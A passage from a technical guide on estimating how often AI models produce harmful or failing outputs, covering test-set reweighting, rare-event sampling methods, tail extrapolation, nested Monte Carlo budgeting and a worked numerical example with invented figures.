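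A failure frequency depends on the pattern of use as much as on the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that their estimates of how often models produce runaway answers varied substantially across several artificial distributions of prompts. They warn that their probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of what happens in deployment.

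The same warning applies to benchmarks, because their designers choose prompts to be hard, varied or easy to grade. The 313 questions that Angell and colleagues used are all harmful, so an average over them applies only to harmful requests. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test inputs from past usage or a small beta test. Eshra and colleagues describe OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a behaviour occurs in conversations that resemble real use but is less precise when the behaviour is very rare.

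If the only available test set has the wrong mix, the analyst can reweight it by type of use. Nuclear analysts do something similar when they divide an accident into scenarios whose probabilities they know, simulate each scenario separately and combine the results. This approach is called stratified sampling, and Alban, Darji and colleagues (2017) develop it in *Efficient Monte Carlo methods for estimating failure probabilities*. Their method draws aleatory and epistemic quantities together, so it produces one overall failure probability. In a two-loop model, the analyst would instead stratify the inputs inside each outer pass.

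Suppose a developer has 1,000 test prompts and an estimate of the mix of real use (all figures invented):

| Type of use | Test prompts | Failures | Share of real use | Contribution to φ_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 500 | 10 (2%) | 5% | 0.10% |
| Coding | 300 | 3 (1%) | 35% | 0.35% |
| General chat | 200 | 0 | 60% | 0% |

The raw failure rate is 1.3%, but the reweighted estimate is 0.45%. For fixed shares π_c, its variance with one answer per prompt is

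Σ π_c² φ_c(1−φ_c)/n_c

where φ_c is the failure rate in category c and n_c is the number of prompts tested there. The squared shares mean that thin testing of a common use does the most harm. General chat is the weak point here. Its 200 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, and 60% of that would add 0.9 points to φ_r. Putting the observed zero into the variance formula would hide this completely, so the program should draw each φ_c from an updated distribution instead.

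Reweighting corrects the mix of categories but not the choice of prompts within them. If the medical test prompts are harder than real medical questions, the 2% estimate is too high whatever weight it gets. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of requests that are missing from the test set.

### Inputs that somebody chooses

All of this assumes that inputs arrive from some distribution, whatever the model does with them. Attackers break that assumption, because they keep what works. Someone who finds a prompt with q_r(x) = 0.9 will use it again and share it, and its frequency in earlier usage then says nothing about its frequency next week. Even a weak prompt can serve a patient attacker. If q_r(x) is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

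1 − (1−0.001)ᵐ

or about 95% after 3,000 attempts.

A frequency still makes sense for attacks that don't adapt. Jones and colleagues simulated such attacks by having a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances without seeing which ones succeeded. A developer could treat such attempts as one more category of use, with an uncertain share. For attackers who adapt, it is more useful to estimate how likely an attacker with a stated number of attempts and level of expertise is to succeed than to average over past inputs. The program can draw whole attack campaigns in the inner loop and record the share that succeed, as it does for an agent's tasks. That share is conditional on the attack methods the testers knew about, and the developer should not average it with results from ordinary use.

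### Failures too rare for plain sampling

To estimate a failure frequency of one in a million to within about 10%, an analyst would need about 100 failures, and so about 100 million answers. Alban and colleagues suggest that even their improved sampling may not be enough for probabilities below about one in 10,000. The alternatives depend on whether the failure is a rare answer or a reaction to a rare input.

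**Rare answers to a known input.** Importance sampling draws answers from a second model that fails more often, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. If p(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to input x, and s(y|x) is the same probability for the second model, then

estimate of q_r(x) = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) p(yᵢ|x)/s(yᵢ|x)

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the k answers come from the second model. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely from the second model, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

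Angell and colleagues built the second model by steering the original. They measured the average difference between the original's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added it to the activations as the model generated text. Because the weights become erratic when the two models differ too much, they also mixed in some of the original model's word probabilities or switched back to the original after the opening words. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

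That check covers failure rates down to roughly one in 10,000, since Angell and colleagues excluded questions with no failures in 10,000 samples. They also report probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too low to verify by sampling. If the original model can fail in a way that the steered model rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sampled answers won't reveal the error. The method also requires access to the weights.

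In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be a model's top choice for the next one. They generated random inputs from eight simple distributions, drawing each token independently. Their models had only one, two or four layers, so they could find the true probabilities by brute force, using about 4.3 billion samples per distribution. They kept 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then had each method estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

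Wu and Hilton tested two approaches. The first was importance sampling over inputs, which used the model's gradients to search for inputs that favour the target output. The second extrapolated from the model's activations without finding any such input. The better version of the second approach splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent and recombines the parts across samples in every possible pairing, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling performed best, and both approaches outperformed plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton scored the methods after adjusting their estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

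*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without that adjustment. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The recombination method avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest events. The paper's own method, which moves step by step through the space of activations towards the target, was less biased but had more scattered errors.

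The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates relative to overestimates. The score Wu and Hilton used penalises an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as much as one ten times too high, which favours the method that gives higher estimates. With roughly equal penalties, Parulekar and Liu's method did better or about as well. A safety analyst will probably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate. Above all, a program should never use an estimate of zero unadjusted, since it would then treat the model as incapable of failing.

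Neither study closely resembles real use. Importance sampling over inputs requires the exact probability of every input under the pattern of use. That probability is easy to calculate for independent random tokens but unknown for real requests. A single token is also a much simpler event than a harmful answer.

Subset simulation, which engineers developed for structures that rarely fail, breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. The program draws a batch of inputs, keeps the worst tenth, and makes small random changes to them to fill a new batch with inputs that are at least as bad. It repeats this until some of the inputs count as failures. If the program keeps the worst tenth four times and 30% of the last batch fail, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000.

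Eshra and colleagues applied this to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through ordinary queries without access to the weights. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. The failures they studied were excessively long answers and, for the open models, also repetitive ones, both of which come in degrees. A plain refusal gives the method no intermediate scores to work with, so the method would need a grader that can tell a firm refusal from a hesitant one.

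### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Jones and colleagues took a different approach, in which the analyst measures q_r(x) on a modest number of inputs and extrapolates from the largest values. They transform each probability to ψ = −ln(−ln q_r(x)). If Q_ψ(n) is the value that one input in n exceeds, extreme value theory suggests that for large n

ln(1/n) = a·Q_ψ(n) + b

with constants a and b, which they fit to the ten highest scores.

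As a hypothetical example, suppose that one test input in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻³, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻². Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks from 3 to 2, a factor of 1.5, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in n. For one input in 10,000 the exponent is 1.33, or a failure probability of about 5%. For one in 100,000 it is 0.89, or about 13%. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 inputs, none of which fails more than about 1% of the time, we would therefore expect a deployment of 100,000 inputs to include one that fails about 13% of the time.

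To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores ψ. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extrapolation from the top ten | Normal fit to all scores |
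|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a high threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have missed by much more. The extrapolation was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit, which makes it the safer of the two.

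These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because a single run of the model gives that directly. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error in the highest failure probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although the selected cases had much higher probabilities to begin with. In every experiment, the test and deployment requests came from the same source, and the deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test.

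The inner loop can combine the measured probabilities with the forecast ones. Jones and colleagues draw a random number u between 0 and 1. With m test inputs, they take the u-th quantile of the measured probabilities if u is below 1 − 1/m and the forecast quantile otherwise. Averaging many draws gives φ_r. The forecast may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the same error affects every use, so the analyst should draw a correction factor for the forecast tail once per outer pass.

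### From a frequency to a number of failures

An operator usually wants to know how many failures to expect in N uses. If inputs arrive independently, the number of failures given the run follows a binomial distribution with mean Nφ_r. Variation in q_r(x) between inputs doesn't change this distribution, because each use draws a new input. For rare failures, a Poisson distribution with the same mean is almost identical, so the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − exp(−Nφ_r). People easily confuse this chance with the expected number of failures. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and approximate the chance of at least one as 1. The expected number is 1, but the chance is about 63%, and about 37% of days would have no harmful output.

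Real inputs often arrive in bursts. A user retries a request that went wrong, a script sends the same prompt all night, or thousands of people copy a prompt from social media. If inputs come in bursts of m identical requests, and the model samples a new answer to each, the variance of the number of failures is

N(m·σ²_input + σ²_output)

With m = 1 this is the binomial variance. In the earlier example, where a model fails half the time on 2% of inputs, a million uses produce 10,000 failures on average. The standard deviation is about 100 if every input is new and about 700 if inputs come in bursts of 100. If instead the model failed 1% of the time on every input, σ²_input would be zero and bursts would not change the standard deviation.

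Bursts of identical requests make rare failures arrive together. Suppose that a model always fails on one input in a million and never on the others, and that a day's million uses arrive as 1,000 bursts of 1,000 identical requests. The expected number of failures is still 1, but there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of 1,000 or more. The operator would never see just one or two failures in a day, so having enough staff to handle that many would not help.

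The analyst can simulate bursts by drawing an input, a burst size from usage records, and then a separate answer for each request. Without such detailed records, a negative binomial distribution, which is a Poisson whose mean varies at random, can match the extra variance in past counts. Those counts should come from a single model with a steady number of users, because model updates and user growth also make counts vary. As N grows, the burst term in the failure share shrinks in proportion to m/N, but the uncertainty about φ_r does not shrink. Bursts therefore matter most for daily counts and rare failures, while over a year of heavy use the spread in the total comes mainly from the outer loop.

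## Choosing sample sizes and removing simulation noise

Each outer pass has its own failure frequency φ, but a program that simulates n uses records only φ̂, the share of those uses that failed. φ̂ varies from pass to pass both because φ varies and by chance, so a histogram of φ̂ tends to be wider than the probability-of-frequency distribution the analyst wants. Adding outer passes smooths the histogram but doesn't remove this extra width.

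### How much too wide the curve is

For independent uses, the recorded shares have the variance already given for the share of real uses that fail, which follows from the law of total variance:

Var(φ̂) = Var(E[φ̂ | φ]) + E[Var(φ̂ | φ)] = Var(φ) + E[φ(1−φ)]/n

Suppose φ has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.005, and each pass simulates 1,000 uses. Then E[φ(1−φ)] is about 0.0196, and dividing it by 1,000 gives the variance added by simulation noise. The variance of the recorded shares is therefore about 0.000025 + 0.0000196, so their standard deviation is about 0.0067, a third larger than that of φ.

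The effect on the tail is larger. If φ is roughly normal, it exceeds 3% with a probability of about 2.3%, but about 6.6% of the recorded shares will be above 3%. An approver with a 3% limit would think a violation is almost three times as likely as it is.

When failures are rare, the relative noise in a pass depends mainly on how many failures it produces. If c is the relative spread of φ (standard deviation over mean), each pass needs about 10/c² failures on average to keep the apparent standard deviation within 5% of the true one. In the example c is 0.25, so a pass needs 160 failures, or 8,000 uses. If the mean were one in a million and c were 0.5, a pass would need 40 million uses.

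### Subtracting the noise

Analysis of variance, the standard method for separating differences between groups from differences within them, gives a correction. If s² is the variance of the recorded shares over m passes, then

estimate of Var(φ) = s² − (1/m) Σ φ̂ⱼ(1−φ̂ⱼ)/(n−1)

The divisor is n−1 because φ̂(1−φ̂) is slightly too small on average. *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation* (Sun, Apley and Staum, 2011) shows that an estimator of this type is unbiased under mild conditions.

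There is an even simpler version, which Liu and Zhang (2024) describe in *A Tutorial on Nested Simulation*. The program simulates two uses with one outer draw and a third use with a different outer draw. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, it averages

Y₁(Y₂ − Y₃)

over many such triples. The first product estimates how often two uses of the same system both fail, which is E[φ²]. The second estimates how often uses of two unrelated systems both fail, which is (E[φ])². The difference is Var(φ).

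The corrected variance can be negative, especially with few training runs. In the invented example, if the analyst tests real models 1,000 times each, this happens about 36% of the time with three runs and 9% with ten. A negative estimate means that the tests were too noisy to show how much the runs differ, not that the runs are all alike. The analyst can report an upper limit for the spread, test each model more, or fit the hierarchical model, in which a prior on the spread rules out negative values. Replacing a negative value with zero is harmless in a single report, but doing so in many studies and averaging the results overestimates the typical spread. If a simulation with thousands of passes gives a clearly negative value, the likely cause is a programming error or uses that are not independent.

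The correction fixes the variance but leaves the curve unchanged. A rough remedy is to multiply each share's distance from the overall mean by the ratio of the corrected standard deviation to the apparent one. In the example this ratio is 0.75, so a recorded 3.1% becomes about 2.8%. The remedy works when the noise and the true distribution have similar shapes. It works badly when many passes record no failures, because it moves all of them to the same value.

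### Dividing a fixed budget

When the total number of simulated uses is fixed, the best balance between passes and uses per pass depends on what the analyst wants to estimate.

Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, studied the probability that a quantity exceeds a limit. Their outer loop draws the state of financial markets at a future date, and their inner loop estimates what a portfolio would then be worth. With n inner draws, the estimated probability of a large loss is wrong by about θ/n, where θ is a constant that depends on the problem. Its variance is about α(1−α)/m, where α is the true probability and m is the number of outer draws. Minimising the total error for a budget of B = mn gives

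n ∝ B^(1/3) and m ∝ B^(2/3)

The mean squared error then falls as B^(−2/3), so halving the typical error takes eight times the budget, compared with four times for ordinary Monte Carlo. The same split is best for estimating a percentile.

In one of their examples, with a budget of 1,024 inner draws, the best split used fewer than six per pass. That is far too few for most AI failures, because one simulated use provides very little information about a small φ. The table applies their formula to the earlier example, with a budget of 10 million uses and a true probability of 2.3% that φ exceeds 3%.

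| Outer passes | Uses per pass | Average excess | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 700 | 14,300 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

The middle row is close to the best split, with about 20 times as many uses per pass as passes. Passes would outnumber uses per pass only if the budget exceeded about 90 billion.

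The proof assumes that the true values and the simulation errors have a smooth joint density. Shares of failures don't have one, because they can only be multiples of 1/n. With 33 uses per pass, a single failure puts the share above the 3% limit, but with 34 it doesn't. A system that fails in 2% of uses would appear to break the limit in 49% of passes with 33 uses and in 15% with 34. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a simulation of a clinic that treats a patient only if the estimated chance of success is above 35%. Each simulated treatment either worked or failed, and the error fluctuated with the number of inner draws instead of falling steadily. The effect fades once each pass has many failures.

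Rainforth and colleagues also proved that if the final quantity is a smooth but curved function of the inner average, both sample sizes have to grow, and a program that increases only m will settle on a wrong answer. With two loops, the mean squared error again shrinks at best as B^(−2/3). A third level slows this to B^(−1/2), so halving the root-mean-square error takes 16 times the budget. An analyst would need a third level to find, for each possible method, what share of a year's releases breaks a limit. These rates describe very large budgets. In one of their tests, the theoretical best m was B^(2/3), but the best m in practice was nearer B^(0.5) with a budget of 1,000 and B^(0.6) with 10 million.

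Estimating the variance of φ is much cheaper. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of inner draws stays bounded however large the budget becomes, so all further spending should go on outer draws. An approximate calculation shows why. If the recorded shares are roughly normal, the corrected variance has a standard error of about

√(2/m) × (Var(φ) + E[φ(1−φ)]/n)

For a fixed product mn, this is smallest when n equals E[φ(1−φ)]/Var(φ), where noise and true variation contribute equally. In the example, n is then 783 uses per pass, whether the total is one million uses or one billion. The same 10 million uses would then cover about 12,800 passes and give the standard deviation of φ to within about 1.3%. Estimating the chance of breaking the 3% limit would require about 18 times as many uses per pass.

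The constants depend on the unknown distribution of φ, so the analyst needs a small pilot simulation to estimate them. Liu and Zhang describe a method that estimates them by resampling the pilot results.

### Simulated passes and real training runs

These calculations treat an outer draw as free. That is reasonable when the program draws φ from a fitted distribution, but not when each outer draw is a model that somebody has to train. Suppose that one training run costs as much as C test answers. If C is large, the best number of tests per run for estimating the variance is about

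n = √(2C × E[φ(1−φ)]/Var(φ))

With C at one million (again invented), that is about 40,000 tests for each model. Simulation noise would then add only about 2% to the variance, and nearly all the remaining error would come from having few runs.

Simulating more passes cannot make up for having too few training runs. A million passes from a distribution fitted to three training runs will produce a smooth curve that is still based on only three runs. If repeating the simulation moves a percentile by a tenth of a point while the fit leaves it uncertain by a whole point, there is no reason to simulate more passes.

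### Giving every run the same prompts

A developer who tests several real models can give each one a fresh sample of prompts or give all of them the same sample. To see the difference, write the probability that the model from run r fails on prompt x as

q_r(x) = φ_r + d(x) + g_r(x)

Here d(x) is how much more often models fail on x than usual, averaged over runs, and g_r(x) is run r's additional tendency to fail on x. Both average to zero over the pattern of use. The input variance from the inner loop splits into σ²_d, from d, and σ²_g, from g.

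With fresh prompts, one run may look worse than another only because it drew harder ones. With shared prompts, every run has the same luck, so the d(x) terms cancel when the developer compares runs. If each model answers each of n prompts once, the variance between the measured rates is

Var(φ) + (σ²_g + σ²_output)/n

Using the same prompts for every run doesn't remove the noise from sampled answers. It also doesn't remove σ²_g, because runs differ in which prompts make them fail. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.81 between runs of one recipe, which implies that shared prompts would have removed roughly four fifths of the input variance in comparisons between those runs. The share could be much lower for rare failures that depend on a few unusual prompts.

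Shared prompts also require a different correction. Suppose that d(x) accounts for 40% of the variance of a single answer in the earlier example. The noise in the comparison is then only 60% of what the first formula assumes. Subtracting the full amount would give a standard deviation of about 0.0041 instead of 0.005, and with a smaller true spread it could easily give a negative variance. The developer should instead take the table of results, with a row for each run and a column for each prompt, and remove the row and column averages. If R is the mean square of what is left, with (m−1)(n−1) as the divisor, then

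estimate of Var(φ) = s² − R/n

If all runs share a sample of prompts that happens to be hard, every run looks bad. With 1,000 shared prompts, this error in the average failure rate would be about 0.28 percentage points in the example, however many runs the developer tested. Gordy and Juneja describe a similar trade-off for portfolios. Reusing the same simulated prices for every investment saves computing time, but the valuation errors then tend to move together instead of canceling. Shared prompts are therefore good for measuring how much runs differ, but estimating the average failure rate requires as many different prompts as possible.

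### Cheaper algorithms

**Solving the inner loop by formula** removes its noise. If the outer loop draws φ from a fitted distribution, the program should save φ directly, since simulating thousands of uses would only estimate it again with added noise. If an operator wants the number of failures in a million independent uses, one draw from a binomial distribution replaces a million simulated uses. The inner loop is still necessary when no formula covers the event, as with an agent's task.

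When the unknown facts have only a few possible values, the program doesn't need to sample them. If a method produces either good or bad models, the program can estimate the failure frequency for each kind separately and weight it by the probability of that kind. Rainforth and colleagues show that the error then falls as fast as in ordinary Monte Carlo.

**Latin hypercube sampling** spreads the outer draws more evenly than ordinary random sampling. The program cuts the distribution of each uncertain quantity into m slices of equal probability, draws once from each slice, and pairs the slices of different quantities at random. With 100 ordinary passes, there is a 37% chance that none falls in the worst 1% of a given quantity, whereas a Latin hypercube of the same size always includes one. The method works best when the uncertain quantities have separate, roughly additive effects. It does not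 reduce noise in the inner loop, and the usual standard error formula does not apply, so the analyst should repeat the whole design several times with new random numbers.

**Reweighting one inner sample** saves the most time when the model is slow to run. The program simulates one set of uses and reuses it in every outer pass, with weights that correct for the difference between the distribution it came from and the one that the pass requires. Liu and Zhang report that the mean squared error can then fall in proportion to 1/B. For AI, this method suits cases where the developer is uncertain how the system will be used. The developer collects 10,000 answers once, and each pass changes only the weights on medical, coding and other requests. The method is much less suitable when the training run is uncertain, because nobody can calculate the weights for a model that does not exist. Adding passes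 also does not reduce the errors in the one sample, since all the passes share it.

**Surrogate models** predict φ from the outer-loop quantities, using a limited number of noisy inner loops. In Liu and Zhang's comparison of several kinds, regression works even with one inner draw per pass, but more computation can't remove the error that remains when the chosen equation doesn't fit φ exactly. Kernel smoothing, which averages the results of nearby passes, avoids that limit, but its error falls more slowly as the number of uncertain quantities grows. With one or two quantities, the error falls as fast as in ordinary Monte Carlo, but with ten, halving it takes 64 times the computation. A surrogate could reasonably relate φ to the mix of requests or the strictness of a filter, but not to the billions of numbers in a model's weights.

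**Decoupled methods** avoid running one loop inside the other. In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, Tootchi and Du (2025) choose a few values of the epistemic quantity, calculate the failure probability at each, and combine the results with weights from Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a rule for averaging over a normal distribution. Suppose that ln φ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.70 and that the median of φ is 0.1%. The three-point version gives the median a weight of 2/3 and the points √3 standard deviations either side of it on the log scale a weight of 1/6 each. The resulting average φ is 0.1277%, compared with an exact value of 0.1278%. But three points for each of ten uncertain quantities would make 59,049 combinations, and averages alone don't give the percentiles.

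Tootchi and Du do the inner calculation with methods from structural engineering that approximate the boundary between safe and failing conditions near the most likely point of failure. A language model has no obvious boundary of this kind, because its inputs are text and a small change of wording can change the result abruptly. The quadrature in the outer loop should be easier to apply to language models.

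*Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removes the nesting in another way. The method gives the epistemic quantities an artificial distribution, simulates everything together, and then divides the joint density by the artificial one to recover the distribution of outcomes for each epistemic value. The artificial distribution only serves to cover the range, so the method also works when the analyst has bounds for a quantity but no probabilities. The paper calculates the joint density using equations of motion, and its examples include a vibrating structure and a car's crash box. A chatbot has no comparable equations, but an analyst could borrow the idea by simulating one use for each of many outer draws and fitting a surrogate to the results.

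Some savings apply only to particular questions, such as the chance of breaking a limit. To estimate that chance, Gordy and Juneja run a short inner loop first and continue only if the result is not clearly on the safe side. With a 3% limit, a pass with two failures in its first 1,000 uses can stop there, but one with 28 has to continue. They also reduce the bias by calculating the result from all the inner draws and from each half of them, then taking twice the full result minus the average of the two half results. In an example with 32 inner draws and a true probability of 1%, this cut the average error from 0.09 percentage points to 0.003 and raised the standard deviation by about a quarter.

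### When one loop is enough

An analyst who wants only the predictive probability that the next use fails can use a single loop that redraws the outer-loop facts for every simulated use. This works because, as Rainforth and colleagues explain, the average of an average is itself a single average. If outer draws take little compute, simulating one use per draw is also the most efficient choice.

The single event can cover more than one use, such as a whole month of uses. To estimate the chance of at least one failure in a month, the program draws the facts once for each simulated month, simulates every use that month with them, and records whether any use failed. The average of these records over many months is unbiased, however few uses a month contains.

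Estimating powers of φ takes slightly more care. In the earlier example of an assistant checked by a copy of itself, the two fail together in five uses per million. Estimating φ from 100 uses per pass and squaring the result would give about 15 per million on average. Rainforth and colleagues instead multiply two independent estimates from the same pass, one for each copy. This gives the right average even if each estimate comes from a single use.

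One loop cannot give the distribution of φ, its percentiles, or the probability that it exceeds a limit. The program needs to either compute φ directly in each pass or run an inner loop long enough to estimate it.

### Checking convergence

A percentile depends on the few passes near it, so it takes more passes to stabilize than the average does. With 1,000 passes, the reported 95th percentile may actually lie between about the 93.6th and 96.4th percentiles, at 95% confidence. With 100 passes, the range is about the 91st to the 99th. These ranges cover only the noise from the outer loop. The checks below also test for other faults.

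| Check | Visible sign of a fault | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Double the uses per pass | The curve narrows and its 95th percentile falls | The inner loop is too short |
| Repeat everything with new random numbers | The average is steady but the percentiles move | There are too few outer passes |
| Plot the recorded shares | Many are exactly zero, or the bars have regular gaps | Each pass has too few failures |
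| Widen the outer distribution on purpose | The curve hardly changes, and every pass gives nearly the same share | The program redraws the outer facts for every use |
| Give every pass the same φ | The variance of the shares differs from φ(1−φ)/n | If it is larger, uses within a pass are linked; if it is smaller, passes share prompts or random numbers |
| Compare the average with a one-loop estimate | The two differ by more than their standard errors | The weights or the shares of each type of use are wrong |
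| Apply the variance correction to invented data with a known spread | The answer is consistently too low or negative | The correction assumes fresh prompts but the runs shared them |
| Find the largest weights after reweighting | A handful of draws carry most of the total | The sample is too unlike the distribution that the pass requires |
| Run full inner loops at points that the surrogate has not used | Its errors mostly have the same sign, especially for high φ | The surrogate is too simple, or has too few examples of bad systems |

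## A complete example with numbers

Suppose that a developer has trained an assistant and expects customers to use it 1,000,000 times a month. The assistant and all the figures for it are invented. From earlier training runs, an analyst has fitted a lognormal run-to-run distribution to the failure frequency φ, with a median of 10⁻⁵ and a log standard deviation σ of 1:

φ = 10⁻⁵ × exp(σZ)

where Z follows a standard normal distribution. The mean is 10⁻⁵ × exp(σ²/2), or about 1.65×10⁻⁵. The 5th percentile is about 1.9×10⁻⁶ and the 95th about 5.2×10⁻⁵. A month has a million uses, so a model with a φ of 10 per million will have 10 failures in an average month.

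There is very little real evidence on σ. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters, which its developers trained on the same data with three different seeds. On one test of 50 trials, the three models failed 3, 9 and 18 times. The logarithms of those counts have a standard deviation of 0.90, or roughly 0.8 after a correction for the small number of trials. Three runs are compatible with a σ from about 0.5 to 5.7. The model is also tiny, and its failures are thousands of times more common than the invented ones, so the result can't justify a σ of 1 for a frontier system, though it does suggest that 1 is not an outlandish value to try.

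### Running the two loops

Every use in the month shares one training run, so the outer loop draws the run and the inner loop draws the uses:

```
m = 100,000                              # number of outer passes
for j = 1 to m:                          # outer loop: one training run
    draw z from Normal(0, 1)
    φ = 0.00001 * exp(z)
    count_j = 0
    for i = 1 to 1,000,000:              # inner loop: one month of uses
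        with probability φ, add 1 to count_j
report the average count and the share of counts above 40
```

As before, one binomial draw can replace the inner loop. Unwin and colleagues' weld program had the same two-loop structure, except that it drew all the epistemic values before the outer loop began, then drew a full set of aleatory values for each epistemic value.

The table shows eight passes, with two simulated months in each. The random numbers are the decimal digits of π taken in pairs (14, 15, 92 and so on), so that anyone can check the results. The first eight pairs determine the percentile of φ in each pass, and the next sixteen determine the monthly counts.

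| Pass | Percentile of φ | φ per million uses | Failures in month 1 | Failures in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14th | 3.4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 15th | 3.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 92nd | 40.8 | 37 | 35 |
| 4 | 65th | 14.7 | 14 | 17 |
| 5 | 35th | 6.8 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 89th | 34.1 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 79th | 22.4 | 26 | 30 |
| 8 | 32nd | 6.3 | 6 | 8 |

The two months in a pass are similar because they share a model. Most of the variation is between passes, and an operator will experience only one pass.

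With 100,000 passes, the program would estimate a probability near 8% with a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. Numerical integration over the lognormal curve gives the same probabilities without simulation noise, and nearly all the figures below come from it.

### Redrawing the run for every use

Moving the draw of φ inside the inner loop looks like a small change:

```
for j = 1 to m:
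    count_j = 0
    for i = 1 to 1,000,000:
        draw z from Normal(0, 1)         # a new training run for every use
        φ = 0.00001 * exp(z)
        with probability φ, add 1 to count_j
```

Each use now fails with the average probability of 1.65×10⁻⁵, independently of the others. The program still has two `for` lines, but it is a one-loop model because nothing stays fixed during the month. With the random numbers from month 1 of the table, its eight counts are 15, 16, 14, 16, 15, 14, 20 and 16.

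| | Two loops | One loop |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a month | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Standard deviation | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 1 to 53 | 10 to 23 |
| Chance of more than 40 failures | 8.4% | 1 in 3.7 million |
| Chance of a month with no failures | 2.3% | 1 in 14 million |
| Chance of no failures in 100,000 uses | 38% | 19% |

Both models give the correct expected number of failures, so an analyst who checked only the average would not notice the one-loop model's error. But an operator who can handle 40 failures a month has about a one-in-twelve chance of getting more than that, and the one-loop model puts this chance near zero. It also understates the chance of a month with very few failures.

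The difference comes from dependence between uses. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that analysts may miss this dependence if they model the uncertainty incorrectly. Here, one failure is evidence that the model came from a bad run, which makes further failures more likely. The one-loop program removes the dependence by giving every use its own run.

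A single use still has the same probability of failure in both programs, 1.65×10⁻⁵, much as the pooled results matched in the weld study.

### A clean test of 100,000 uses

Before release, the developer tests the model on 100,000 uses drawn from the real pattern of use. The grader makes no mistakes, and the model does not fail once. The chance of seeing no failures was 38% under the two-loop model.

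To update the distribution, the analyst gives each outer draw a weight equal to its chance of passing the test, (1−φ)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is very close to exp(−100,000φ). The eight draws started with equal weights of 12.5% each:

| φ per million uses | Chance of a clean test | Weight after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 71% | 25.1% |
| 3.5 | 70% | 24.7% |
| 6.3 | 53% | 18.8% |
| 6.8 | 51% | 17.8% |
| 14.7 | 23% | 8.1% |
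| 22.4 | 11% | 3.7% |
| 34.1 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 40.8 | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The weighted average of these eight values is 6.8 per million. The mean of the full distribution is also 6.8, although such close agreement from eight draws is luck.

| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile of φ | 1.9 per million | 1.3 per million |
| Median | 10 per million | 5.3 per million |
| Mean | 16.5 per million | 6.8 per million |
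| 95th percentile | 52 per million | 17 per million |
| Chance of more than 40 failures in a month | 8.4% | 0.16% |

The test cut the 95th percentile to a third of its earlier value but lowered the 5th percentile much less, because good models and very good models both tend to pass. Even with one failure, which had a 26% chance of happening, the mean would have fallen to 11.2 per million.

A one-loop model treats every use as if it had its own training run. The 100,000 test uses without a failure would therefore not change the probability that the next use fails, and the expected number of failures would stay at 16.5 a month.

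The updated curve is still too wide to replace with its mean of 6.8 per million. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, allow this kind of shortcut once there is enough data to make the outer layer's relative spread sufficiently small, but in this example the spread falls only from 1.31 to 0.81. An analyst who treated φ as exactly 6.8 per million would calculate practically no chance of more than 40 failures, when the chance is about 1 in 600.

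### Why the answer still depends on the prior

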